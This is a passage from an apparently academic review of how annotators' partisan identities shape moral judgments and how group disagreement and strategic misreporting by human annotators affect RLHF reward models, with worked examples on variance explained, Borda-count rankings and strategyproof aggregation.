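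In one experiment, 3,402 Americans each recommended sentences for five offenders. On average, they recommended slightly less than a year in jail for the least severe acts and 4.1 years for the most severe. They added about four months when the offender belonged to the opposing party. In the other experiment, 3,065 people had to choose which of two offenders should go free, and they were 6 percentage points more likely to free a member of their own party. Democrats and Republicans ranked the acts in much the same order of seriousness.

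The bias was absent among the least polarised participants, but it appeared among those who rated their own party about 25 points warmer than the other on a 100-point scale. Party had more influence on how likely participants thought it was that the offender had been protesting for a good cause than on the sentences they chose. The two answers were only weakly correlated (−0.155), so people could sympathise with an ally and still want to punish them. Phillips and colleagues did not tell participants what the protest was about, which they acknowledge may have led them to underestimate the effects of identity.

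Party seems to matter more when the violence is between partisans. In *Mind the Gap*, participants read about a beating at a political rally in which the parties of the attacker and the victim varied. Democrats and Republicans both thought the same violence was more justified when the victim belonged to the other party, and the effect was similar in size for both. Strong partisans were nearly three times as likely to justify violence against the other side as against their own. Members of both parties also thought violence was more justified after a severe provocation than after a mild one.

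A bias of this kind could be extra concern for allies or hostility to opponents. *Partisan Bias in Episodes of Political Violence* describes an experiment that distinguished the two by including a neutral case, in which participants didn't know anyone's politics. A student had attacked a professor, and participants wanted a harsher penalty than in the neutral case when the professor belonged to their own party. When the professor belonged to the other party, they reacted as they did in the neutral case. The bias in this experiment was extra concern for allies, whereas Robertson and colleagues interpreted their result with political groups as hostility to opponents.

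These differences are in how strongly people condemn violence, and very few people approve of it. Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues (2022) showed in *Current research overstates American support for political violence* that measurement error had inflated earlier survey estimates of that support. Ratings of a beating can differ clearly by party even if almost everyone on both sides thinks it was wrong.

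### Breaking democratic rules

A politician who bends the rules of an election can help a whole party. Teas (2025), in *Partisan or Principled?*, ran two experiments with 2,352 people on such violations of democratic norms, which Petrova (2026) describes in detail in *Both Democrats and Republicans justify undemocratic actions that help their party*. In the first experiment, 980 people read news stories in which an official cut the time allowed for postal voting, ignored warnings about hacked voting machines, or vetoed a popular bill from the opposition. Teas varied whether the act helped the reader's party, hurt it or had no clear effect on it.

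Members of both parties objected less to a violation when it helped their own side, and this effect was larger among Republicans. Republicans were also more tolerant than Democrats of limits on postal voting when their party gained nothing from them. But when Teas gave 1,372 people new stories about closing polling stations or declaring a political group a terrorist organisation, members of the two parties responded almost identically. Teas concludes that the earlier difference came from years of political argument about postal voting rather than a weaker commitment to democracy among Republicans.

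The wording of the question mattered here too. Republicans in the first experiment rated the violations that helped them as fair, but not as more democratic. Similarly, asking annotators which answer is fairer may bring out a partisan difference that a more specific question would not.

Other studies on politicians differ on which party has the stronger double standard. Redlawsk and Walter studied how much voters want to punish politicians for moral violations. Dolan (2024) reports in *Republican voters show leniency toward moral misconduct by party members, study finds* that it was Republicans who went easier on their own side. In the abortion experiment by Reimer and colleagues, liberals had the stronger double standard. Which side is less consistent seems to depend on the issue and the act, so neither result supports a general claim.

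In *It's Not Just Trump*, Littvay, McCoy and Simonovits (2024) surveyed Americans under both Donald Trump and Joe Biden and found that members of each party accepted more violations of democratic norms when their own party held the presidency. According to PsyPost, a psychology news site, this shift explained about a quarter of the total change in attitudes between the two surveys.

Party has a much stronger pull in elections. In an experiment described by the University of Rochester, participants chose between fictional candidates, some of whom took undemocratic positions, and party outweighed every other factor for both Democrats and Republicans. Graham said in an interview with the Niskanen Center that he and Svolik similarly found that few voters put democratic principles above their partisan and ideological interests. A voter can think a candidate's conduct is wrong and still prefer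 that candidate's positions on taxes, judges and abortion to the rival's, so these results don't establish a moral double standard. An annotator rating an answer about that conduct doesn't have to make this trade-off.

*Uncommon and nonpartisan* reports that majorities of both Democrats and Republicans rejected every norm violation in its survey when asked about it directly. The largest gap between the parties was 5.2 percentage points.

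### Taking a position from the party

In all these experiments participants judged an act for themselves, but on many questions people may learn what their party thinks before they form an opinion. Cohen (2003) tested how much this matters by showing American students a welfare programme that was either generous or strict. Without further information, liberals preferred the generous programme and conservatives the strict one. When Cohen told them which party supported the programme, they tended to follow their own party, whatever the programme contained. Reimer and colleagues cite this result to support the view that political identities matter more than causes.

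Later results were more mixed. Bullock (2011), in *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate*, found that when people had information about a policy, it affected their attitudes at least as much as their party's position did. Barber and Pope (2019), in *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, used issues on which Trump had expressed both liberal and conservative views. Some Republicans moved towards whichever view the researchers attributed to him. Strong Republicans and people who knew little about politics were among the most likely to do so.

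These experiments separate party from content better than the protest studies do, because researchers can put either party's label on the same proposal. They support the idea that party loyalty can produce an opinion, but they don't prove that people stop caring about values. A person who trusts a party to share their values can reasonably treat its endorsement as evidence about a complicated policy.

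Like the election survey, though, the experiments are about policies, and most people can tell whether a selfish choice is unfair without their party's guidance. Party cues should matter more for new or technical questions, such as how a chatbot should answer someone who asks whether a particular election rule is just. An annotator might then get their party's position from the news, even if neither answer names a party.

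### Misjudging the other side's morality

People might apply different standards to opponents partly because they have a false picture of them. Graham, Nosek and Haidt (2012), in *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives*, had 2,212 Americans fill in a questionnaire about moral concerns. Some answered for themselves, and others answered as they thought a typical liberal or conservative would. Those who guessed were right about the direction of the differences between liberals and conservatives but exaggerated their size. They overestimated how extreme both sides were, including their own.

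The error is far larger for violence. Dartmouth's *Americans Support Democratic Norms, Elected Officials Don’t* (2024) reports that up to 59% of Americans thought members of the other party supported assault, while actual support was 3%. More in Common's *From Our Archives* also notes that Americans tend to overestimate their opponents' support for political violence. Someone who overestimates this support may excuse a punch thrown at an opponent because it looks like self-defence.

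*Double Standards and Moral Misperceptions Among Political Partisans* (Buterbaugh, Ng and Gawronski, 2026) tested 455 people for misperceptions and double standards. Democrats and Republicans each thought the other party was more spiteful and more supportive of partisan violence and undemocratic candidates. The gap on violence was wider among people who saw a bigger difference in how well the parties follow norms. But the study found no double standard on its other measures, so a low opinion of opponents doesn't affect every judgment about them.

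People may also misread their opponents' answers to moral dilemmas. In *Beyond Trolleyology*, Gawronski and Ng (2024) point out that someone who would kill one stranger to save five may care a great deal about the five or may care little about killing. Someone who refuses may be following a moral rule or may just prefer not to act. Gawronski and Ng separate these possibilities with four versions of each dilemma, which vary whether the action does more good than harm and whether a moral rule forbids or requires it. A researcher could have liberals and conservatives answer all four versions, first for themselves and then as they think an opponent would, to test whether they exaggerate how little their opponents care about consequences or about moral rules.

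### Where the first link holds

Moral judgments follow political sides, at least in the United States, where researchers ran nearly all of these experiments. Party changed people's judgments even when politics was irrelevant, as in the puzzle task. Class, race and gender had little or no consistent effect in the protest experiments, although Phillips and colleagues found that Black participants were more lenient towards Black offenders. A developer who records only annotators' age, gender and race could therefore miss party, the group difference that matters most on contested questions.

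People show less bias when they share a rule and the act clearly breaks it. In cases of serious assault, for example, they mostly apply the rule to both sides, and the offender's party shifts the sentence by months. Which side benefits can make a large difference when people disagree about the rule itself, as with disruptive protest over abortion. Side-taking theory predicts roughly this pattern. The largest effects are the hardest to interpret, because on such disputed questions loyalty and sincere belief in the cause usually lead to the same judgment.

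The evidence suggests that annotators' politics would predict their judgments of the bus strike better than their occupations would. A left-leaning manager might side with the strikers, and a conservative driver might defend the colleague who kept working. If the prompt said that the strikers supported a party the annotator opposes, some annotators would probably judge them more harshly. Most prompts don't include such information, so loyalty is less able to affect the choice.

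## How much of annotators' disagreement comes from the groups they belong to?

If annotators judge as the participants in those experiments did, their ratings should also differ by politics. Researchers can measure such differences by comparing two groups' average ratings or by calculating how much of the variance in ratings group membership explains. The averages can differ reliably even when group membership explains almost none of the variance.

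### A reliable gap can explain very little

Suppose 1,000 annotators rate how harmful it would be for a chatbot to tell the bus driver that workers owe the strikers nothing. Half of them lean left and half lean right. They use a scale from 0 to 100, and exactly 100 people give each of the ratings in this table:

| Annotators | Ratings (100 people each) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 14, 34, 54, 74, 94 | 54 |
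| Right-leaning | 6, 26, 46, 66, 86 | 46 |

The averages differ by 8 points. With 500 people in each group, the margin of error on that difference is about 3.5 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Yet people in the same group differ by as much as 80 points. Each group's average lies 4 points from the overall average of 50, so the variance between the groups is $4^2 = 16$. Inside each group, people lie 40, 20, 0, 20 and 40 points from their own group's average, which gives a variance of 800. The variance explained is

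$$R^2 = \frac{16}{16+800} \approx 0.02$$

Politics accounts for 2% of the disagreement, and the other 98% is between annotators on the same political side. If you picked one annotator from each side at random, the left-leaning one would give the higher rating 60% of the time, compared with 50% if politics made no difference.

With only ten participants, one for each number in the table, politics would still explain 2% of the variance, but the margin of error would be more than 40 points, and nobody could tell the gap from chance. A large study can therefore find many group effects that are statistically significant but tiny.

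Group differences can matter for a reward model even when they explain only a tiny share of the disagreement. If the developer counts every rating above 50 as a vote that the answer is harmful, 60% of left-leaning annotators and 40% of right-leaning ones in the table vote that way, so the majority verdict depends on which side has more annotators. Variance explained is the right measure of how much disagreement comes from groups, but the difference between group averages is a better guide to the effect of changing the mix of annotators.

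Real annotation data can look much like the invented table. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), crowd workers labelled social media posts about US elections. The study measures the link between politics and each label with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1. For a yes-or-no label, the square of V is the share of variance explained. Ideology explained about 7% of the variance in whether workers called a post speculation (V = 0.27), and party explained about 3% (V = 0.17). For the label "conspiracy", party explained about 0.5%. All three results were highly significant (p < 0.001). Republicans were more likely to call a post speculation, but conservatives tended to use the label less, which is hard to explain by loyalty to one side.

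In *Investigating Vaccine Buyer's Remorse* (2026), Democrats, Republicans and independents labelled online comments about regretting a COVID-19 vaccination. Party had a significant effect on how they classified the subject of a comment. But Democrats and Republicans agreed with each other on that label as much as annotators in general did, with both scoring 0.509 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Party had no detectable effect on how they labelled whether the commenter was vaccinated or regretted it.

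### Harm ratings from 100 people

In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) studied both annotators and prompts in unusual detail. They took 5,692 requests to a chatbot and had a language model write 11 versions of each, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful. From these they selected 150 prompts, nearly two-thirds from the middle of the range, where they expected people to disagree. One example is a question about which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents.

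One hundred Americans then rated all 150 prompts from 0 to 100, imagining that the chatbot gave a helpful and accurate answer. A question about the weather in Seattle marked 0, and one about how to traffic children across borders marked 100. Between those two points, annotators used their own values and judgment. They also reported their age, gender, race, education, income, politics and religion, and filled in questionnaires on moral values, empathy and knowledge of AI.

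| Information in the statistical model | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Annotator traits | 2.3% |
| Annotator traits and their interactions with one another | 6.9% |
| Prompt features | 27.3% |

The prompt features were the kinds of harmful action and effect a request might lead to, the values it touched on, and its intended level of harm. An interaction means the effect of one trait depends on another. For example, political differences were larger among annotators who had experienced online abuse.

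Annotators who were more liberal, male or more educated gave lower harm ratings, and those who had experienced more online abuse gave higher ones. The political effect is an average over all 150 prompts, so it measures how strict annotators were in general and can't show whether they were defending a political side.

Loyalty could be strong without affecting this average. Suppose a left-leaning annotator adds 20 points to requests that would hurt unions and subtracts 20 from requests that would hurt employers, while a right-leaning annotator does the reverse. If there are equal numbers of each kind of request, the two annotators will have the same average rating. In *Are we chasing ghosts?*, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026) warn that such cancellation can hide group conflict when researchers pool comments on which groups disagree in opposite directions.

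To detect loyalty, a researcher has to test whether the effect of politics changes from prompt to prompt. Li and colleagues tested for such interactions and found several small ones. For instance, more liberal annotators' ratings rose slightly more when a request involved harm to children. But traits, prompt features and their interactions together explained about 31% of the variance, hardly more than the 29.6% from adding the separate figures for traits and prompts. None of the features recorded which party or group would benefit from an answer, so the analysis could have missed a coalition effect.

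### A fairer comparison for the 2.3%

Li and colleagues argue that the 2.3% looks small partly because of the study's design. They write that most of the variation is between prompts, and that annotators' traits can't explain why one prompt is worse than another.

The range of prompts affects the result. Suppose the 1,000 annotators in the invented example also rated the weather question and the child trafficking question, and everyone rated the first 0 and the second 100. Their opinions about the strike would be the same, but politics would explain about 0.3% of the variance instead of 2%, because the new questions add large differences between prompts without adding any disagreement between annotators.

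A fairer denominator would therefore leave out the differences between prompts. Li and colleagues used a language model's internal representation of each prompt to estimate that the prompts' text could explain, in practice, at most 39.1% of the variance. The remaining 60.9% is roughly the disagreement among people who rated the same prompt, plus any random error. Traits explain 3.8% of that remainder, or 11.3% with their interactions. By this estimate, less than half of the variation was between prompts, so the design limits the traits' share less than Li and colleagues suggest.

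Even this comparison slightly understates the role of traits. An annotator's age or party is the same for every prompt, so on its own it can only explain why some people are stricter than others overall. Ghafouri and colleagues' figures for the same annotators imply that people's average ratings had a standard deviation of roughly 14 points. If single ratings had a standard deviation of about 35 points, differences in overall strictness made up about 16% of the variance in ratings ($14^2/35^2$), and traits explained about a seventh of that 16%.

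But a seventh may be little more than chance would produce. The trait models that Li and colleagues report allowed some prompts to be more harmful than others but did not give each annotator a separate baseline, so they treated 15,000 ratings from only 100 people as independent evidence about traits. Fitting $k$ irrelevant traits to the averages of $n$ people will explain about $k/(n-1)$ of the differences between them by chance. For the ten traits that were significant, that is 10/99, or about a tenth. The model with interactions used 24 predictors, which could explain about a quarter of the differences by chance, and more here because a procedure had selected them for fitting well. Having 1,000 annotators rate 15 prompts each would show much more clearly whether politics has any effect on general strictness.

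### What toxicity and safety data show

Researchers found political differences among annotators before RLHF became standard. In *Detecting Stance in Media on Global Warming* (2020), annotators had to set aside their own views and judge whether a sentence treated global warming as a serious concern. The researchers expected sceptics to see more sentences as exaggerated, and therefore as expressing concern. They found clear evidence of a slight partisan bias.

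*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap et al., 2022) found that more conservative annotators rated anti-Black statements as less toxic and posts in African American English as more toxic. This pattern fits the coalition account better than a general difference in strictness does, because these annotators were more lenient when Black people were the target and harsher when the writing suggested a Black author. But beliefs about race or unfamiliarity with the dialect could produce the same pattern. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, describes a similar case in which community insiders labelled gang-related language differently from academics, perhaps simply because the insiders knew what the words meant.

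Low agreement among annotators is not a sign that groups are in conflict. In one part of the DICES data set (2023), 123 people rated the safety of each of 350 chatbot conversations. According to *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025), their agreement was only 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but demographic traits predicted the ratings only weakly. In a large set of toxicity ratings, agreement was almost as low, at 0.27, yet demographic traits, especially age, predicted the ratings much better.

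Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos studied how opinions split on individual comments in DICES and two collections of toxicity and hate speech ratings, one of them from Sap and colleagues. They linked some of the polarization to annotators' ethnicity and gender, though most of the significant effects were below 0.15 on a scale from −1 to 1. They also found that, for some comments with only five or six annotators, opinion stayed split in every possible group, even groups whose members had nothing in common.

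They found that every DICES comment had a group that could explain the split, but with more than 70 annotators per comment it is easy to find three who agree, so this is weak evidence about real social groups. They suggest that when a comment has few annotators, the group that would explain the split may be missing. They estimate that 20 annotators per comment are enough to link polarization to groups with reasonable reliability, but most RLHF comparisons have only one.

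Many earlier studies also ignored differences between individual annotators. If three of the older annotators happen to be strict and each rates 100 comments, an analysis that ignores who gave which rating will treat their ratings as 300 independent pieces of evidence that older people are strict. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) avoided this problem by estimating a separate baseline for each annotator in four data sets on harmful language. In two of them, one on offensive comments and one on hate speech, no annotator trait had a clear effect on its own. An earlier analysis of the offensiveness data had found such effects, and Maurer and colleagues think the baselines may explain the difference.

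Some effects did replicate. In ratings of toxic comments from several countries, annotators who cared more about protecting vulnerable people rated differently from others, and the difference appeared in both halves when Maurer and colleagues split the annotators at random. In another data set, the most reliable predictor was whether the annotator thought the particular comment should be removed, which is almost the same judgment as the toxicity rating. In the hate speech data, politics predicted ratings only in combination with other characteristics, such as age. Older people gave lower ratings than younger people among strong conservatives, but higher ratings among strong liberals.

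One apparent group effect was an accident of how the comments were assigned. Comments with a lot of slang, misspellings and foreign characters went to more Hindu annotators, who tended to rate them as not hateful. A reward model could learn a false pattern from data like this, and a researcher could mistake it for a religious difference in values.

### From groups to individuals

Even a large difference between groups would not justify a prediction about one annotator. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) warns against inferring an individual's behaviour from their group's average. In the invented table, someone who knows only that an annotator leans left would guess a rating of 54, but 80% of left-leaning annotators gave ratings at least 20 points away from that.

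Orlikowski and colleagues took models that predict how each annotator will label toxic content and added components for groups, such as those based on gender. This did not improve the predictions significantly. Groups may still influence labels, because a model trained on enough of an annotator's own labels may already have learned whatever their group would have added. But the result suggests that group membership is a poor substitute for those labels.

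Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026), in *Learning Moral Diversity*, studied 23 trained annotators who had marked which moral values, such as care or loyalty, tweets expressed. A standard model that ignored who the annotator was had an F1 score of 62.6 out of 100, where a higher score means finding more of the right labels and adding fewer wrong ones. The score rose to 66.8 when the model also learned how readily each annotator used each label, so some of the differences between annotators are just in how freely they apply a label. It reached 72.8 when the model could learn a more complex pattern for each annotator. Ren and colleagues also cite Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), who found that the improvements came mostly from learning about individuals and that shared demographic patterns added little.

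In the PluriHarms data, too, annotators differ in ways that their past ratings reveal but their age, education and politics mostly do not. Li and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4.1 an annotator's own ratings of 100 prompts and had it predict that person's ratings of the other 50. Its predictions were off by 19.6 points on average, compared with 25.4 points when it received the average ratings of all annotators instead.

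The coalition account is consistent with some of this. A questionnaire that asks how liberal someone is may not identify the allies who matter to that person. Two liberals could disagree about the bus strike because one has friends in the union and the other runs a small business. But if everyone has a different set of allies, annotators' judgments won't divide neatly into two camps, and a developer couldn't balance them by recruiting equal numbers from each party.

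### Annotators without a settled opinion

Some disagreement may come from non-attitudes, which Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish from three other kinds of response. A constructed preference is put together on the spot from whatever stands out to the annotator. A measurement artifact comes from a failure of the task, for example when the annotator misunderstands it or doesn't read the answer. A genuine preference reflects what the annotator values, though it may be weakly formed.

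Ghafouri and colleagues applied this scheme to PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot answers. In 44 cases, an annotator had scored the same answer to the same prompt twice, with the scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 of these cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

In one constructed preference, an annotator twice scored a chatbot's neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, giving it 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other. In an artifact, the chatbot had merely repeated the user's words, and the annotator scored the reply 47 and 1. In the genuine preference, the annotator gave 63 and 85 to a reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person.

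Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistent ratings of generic content were all non-attitudes, while inconsistent ratings of value-laden content were mostly constructed preferences. This follows partly from their definitions, which distinguish the two by whether the content gives people anything to have a preference about. Still, someone who is torn about a moral question probably does differ from someone who doesn't care how a chatbot words a greeting.

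Ghafouri and colleagues also used PluriHarms to measure how much unstable ratings matter. No annotator rated the same prompt twice, so the researchers grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm. They called an annotator inconsistent if their ratings varied a lot within a theme, compared with random sets of prompts the same person had rated. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half.

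The 13.2 points is the gap between the more consistent and less consistent halves of the annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues describe it as the shift in the mean rating from filtering out inconsistent annotators, but removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half as much, or 6.6 points. They also report that filtering flips the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. In their appendix, where they simulated panels of five annotators, the verdict changed for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) when they used only the more consistent half, and for 11 when they used only the less consistent half. They don't explain how they got from these counts to 18.6%. Even 11% is a lot of verdicts to change just by including different annotators, although the prompts were borderline by design.

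The measure also may not capture unsettled opinions, because prompts on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. An annotator who gives a low rating to a question about preventing self-harm and a high one to a request for methods is making a sensible distinction, but the measure counts it as variation within a theme. Someone who considers the whole topic dangerous will look more consistent and also give higher ratings. This could account for part of the gap between the two halves.

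Pairs of prompts that mean nearly the same thing give better evidence of instability. Ghafouri and colleagues compared annotators' ratings within three such pairs and found that 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of it.

An annotator with no settled view might answer at random or look for a cue, such as which side a party supports. The party-cue experiments suggest that cues can replace opinions, particularly for people who know little about politics. Neither liberals nor conservatives in PluriHarms were noticeably less consistent, but annotators in both groups could still follow their own party's position when unsure.

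Random answers would reduce the measured difference between groups. If half the annotators on each side answered at random, a real gap of 16 points among the others would shrink to 8. Party cues would increase the difference and make unsure annotators look more consistent, because each would follow the same cue every time. A researcher could distinguish the two by showing annotators the same strike prompt twice, then telling some of them which party supports the strikers and showing it again. If unsure annotators rely on cues, their ratings should become more stable and move towards their party's position. Ghafouri and colleagues varied the wording of prompts but not the party, so their results can't settle the question. Most prompts don't name a party, so in ordinary annotation, chance or an irrelevant detail of the wording is more likely than a party cue to influence unsure annotators.

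### Few ratings of contested moral questions

Almost all of this evidence is about toxic language, hate speech or harmful requests. People may disagree about where to draw the line, but most accept that racial abuse is wrong and that chatbots shouldn't help traffickers. The earlier experiments found that people's sides matter least when they share a rule and the act clearly breaks it, so one would expect small political effects here. The evidence doesn't show that politics would have as little effect on judgments about abortion or the bus strike.

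Data sets on morality often record which values annotators find in a text rather than the annotators' own moral views. The annotators whom Ren and colleagues studied identified the values in a tweet without saying whether they agreed with them. Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025), in *Will Annotators Disagree?*, used 9,324 arguments, mostly on controversial topics. Annotators named the values behind each argument but did not have to say whether they agreed with its conclusion. One annotator linked the argument that a multi-party system would bring in fresh ideas to universalism, the concern for everyone's welfare, while another linked it to achievement and personal security.

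The protest experiments give a rough idea of how large the effect on contested questions could be. If two groups of equal size differ by $d$ standard deviations, measured within the groups, the variance explained is

$$R^2 = \frac{d^2}{d^2+4}$$

In the abortion experiment by Reimer and colleagues, liberals were 0.90 standard deviations more tolerant of protesters on their own side than of those on the other side. By this formula, the protesters' side explains about 17% of the differences in liberals' tolerance. The gap for conservatives was 0.24 standard deviations, so side explains a little over 1% of the differences in their tolerance. These figures combine each person's answers about 25 actions, which reduces random error, so the shares for single ratings would be lower. Even so, 17% is several times the 3.8% of disagreement that all the annotator traits in PluriHarms together explain.

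The direct test would be to change only which side a chatbot's answer helps and see whether annotators rate it differently. A search found no study that does this. The closest result comes from an experiment by Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2018), which *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) describes and repeats with language models. Human coders classified political statements from Austria as positive, neutral or negative, sometimes with a party's name attached. Adding the name changed how they classified the same statement, but only for the Greens and the far-right Freedom Party, which are at the ideological extremes. The researchers suggest that coders use what they know about a party to interpret ambiguous statements. Coders could reasonably do this without being loyal to any party.

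## What happens to group disagreement when judgments are combined into one reward?

If groups of annotators judge a moral question differently, the answer that a reward model favours can depend on how many judgments each group supplies. Suppose that 80% of group X and 30% of group Y prefer answer A to the bus driver's question. If X supplies a share $q$ of the judgments, the overall share for A is

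$$0.8q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.5q$$

| Share of judgments from X | Share preferring A | Reward gap | How often the trained model gives A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 65% | +0.62 | 96% |
| 40% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 30% | 45% | −0.20 | 27% |

The last column again assumes that the starting model gives each answer half the time and that $\beta = 5$. No one's views change between the first row and the last, but the trained model goes from almost always giving A to usually giving B.

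The mix of annotators can reverse the result only when most of X and most of Y prefer different answers, as can happen with contested moral questions. If 80% of X and 60% of Y preferred A, then A would win with any mix, and the reward gap would stay between 0.41 and 1.39.

A developer who knows each annotator's group can weight the judgments so that the groups have equal influence. In the pool that is 30% X, this means counting each judgment from X 1.67 times and each judgment from Y 0.71 times, which raises A's share to 55%. Weighting works only for groups that the developer has recorded, and annotators may not report their group truthfully. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) cites evidence that many workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, falsely claim a required demographic or experience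 to get better-paid work.

Taking a majority vote before fitting the reward model exaggerates whatever lean the pool has. Suppose developers show many similar pairs to panels of five annotators drawn from the pool that is 70% X. A majority of the panel will prefer A in about 76% of pairs, so the reward gap rises from 0.62 to 1.18.

### Why an ordinary reward model behaves like a Borda count

With three or more answers, the result also depends on which answers annotators compare. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when judgments depend on something the reward model never receives, such as who the annotator is, the model ranks answers by Borda count. In a Borda election, voters rank the candidates, and a candidate gets one point from each voter for every rival that voter ranked lower.

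The reason lies in how training fits the scores. When the loss is as low as possible, every answer $a$ satisfies

$$\sum_{c \neq a} \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a-r_c)}} = \sum_{c \neq a} P(a \succ c)$$

The left side adds up how often the model predicts $a$ will beat every other answer $c$, and the right side adds up how often $a$ really did. Raising an answer's score raises its predicted wins, so the answer with more real wins must get the higher score, regardless of which rivals it beat.

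The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a model that can give each answer any score. Real reward models have limited data and must fit many prompts at once, so they will probably match the Borda count only roughly.

Suppose the language model now writes three answers to the driver. A says that working through the strike lets colleagues down, B sets out both sides without a verdict, and C says that the driver owes the strikers nothing. Of the annotators, 60% rank them A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. Per annotator, the Borda scores are:

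- A: $0.6 \times 2 + 0.4 \times 0 = 1.2$
- B: $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 2 = 1.4$
- C: $0.6 \times 0 + 0.4 \times 1 = 0.4$

B wins, although 60% of annotators prefer A to B and 60% prefer A to C. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these annotators gives A a reward of 0, B a reward of 0.31 and C a reward of −1.24. The predictions are wrong for every pair:

| Comparison | Annotators who prefer the first answer | Reward model's prediction |
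|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

One score per answer can't reproduce all three results. B beats C so easily that the model overestimates B's chances against A as well.

If the annotators had seen only A and B, A would have won 60% to 40%. Adding C made B the winner, though C was nobody's first choice. The developer, or the language model that writes the candidate answers, can therefore change the result by adding an answer, even if the annotators stay the same.

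Nobody ranked B last, but whether it is a sensible compromise depends on how strongly people feel, which comparisons don't record. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a similar example in which A is worth 10 to 60% of people and nothing to the rest, while B is worth 3 to nearly everyone. A is worth more on average (6 against 2.8) and a majority prefers it, yet the Borda count puts B first.

The loss can also fall on a minority. In another of their examples, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. Ordinary reward learning would train the chatbot to mention the grant less, which would greatly harm poorer students for a small benefit to the majority.

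No formula can always recover the strength of people's preferences from these comparisons. Suppose half of the annotators prefer B to A and the other half prefer A. B's supporters might care three times as much as A's, or the reverse. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the data would be identical in both cases, so any method would give the same answer for both and be wrong in at least one.

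### Annotators who misreport

Annotators whose group has a stake in the result have a reason to exploit the rule. Suppose the 60% who prefer A support the union and want the chatbot to condemn strike-breaking. They already rank A first, so they can't raise it any higher, but they can lower its main rival, B, by ranking it last, even though they like C less.

| What annotators report | A | B | C | Winner |
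|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.4 | B |
| The 60% rank B last | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | A |
| The 60% rank B last and the 40% rank C first | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.4 | C |

If just over a third of the union's supporters did this, A would win. But the 40% on the other side can respond by moving C to the top, which gets them their second choice instead of their last. The union's supporters then get the answer they like least, which they would have avoided by being honest.

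This kind of misreporting differs from the bias in the protest and violence experiments, where a participant could sincerely think a roadblock was more acceptable for a good cause. The coalition account requires only sincere judgments that favour a side, and the honest rankings in the first row would already include them.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied misreporting mathematically. In one example, two annotators each care about a different quality of an answer. Call them directness and politeness. One answer scores ½ on both, and the other scores ¾ on directness and 0 on politeness. If both annotators are honest, the first answer has the higher total value, 1 against ¾. If the annotator who cares about directness pretends to dislike politeness, the first answer's apparent total falls to ½, so the second answer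 wins. The dishonest annotator gains ¼ and the other loses ½.

They also show that, for one existing method, a single dishonest annotator can make the result almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case by pretending to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody.

A method is strategyproof if no annotator can gain by lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with $k$ annotators, such a method can guarantee at most $1/k$ of the best possible average welfare. With 40 annotators, roughly the number who worked on InstructGPT, that is at most 2.5%. The proof uses a classic theorem about elections, under which a strategyproof rule must either always obey one particular voter or always choose between the same two options. Either kind of rule can lead to very low average welfare. The bound describes the worst case and doesn't predict what would happen with ordinary annotators.

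Using the median score instead of the average partly solves the problem of evaluators misreporting their judgments. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) describes an evaluator who thinks an answer deserves a 3 while two others give it a 6. If the scores are averaged, the evaluator can lower the result from 5 to about 4.3 by giving a 1. This doesn't work with the median, which is 6 whether the evaluator gives a 1 or a 3.

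Kleine Buening and colleagues build on this idea by estimating each annotator's reward function separately and taking the median weight on each feature of an answer. Under further assumptions, annotators can gain less by lying as each supplies more comparisons. But while the median limits the influence of lone exaggerators, it can also ignore minorities. If 60% of annotators have the same weights, the median equals their weights, and the other 40% have no influence.

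Another remedy is to reward accuracy. Hao and Duan give workers more weight when their past reports turn out to be correct, and prove that this makes honesty the best strategy. Their method suits questions such as whether a road is congested, because road sensors later supply the answer. No later measurement can show which annotators were right about the picket line. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) instead uses payments to make honest reporting worthwhile, and its tests simulate a group that misreports.

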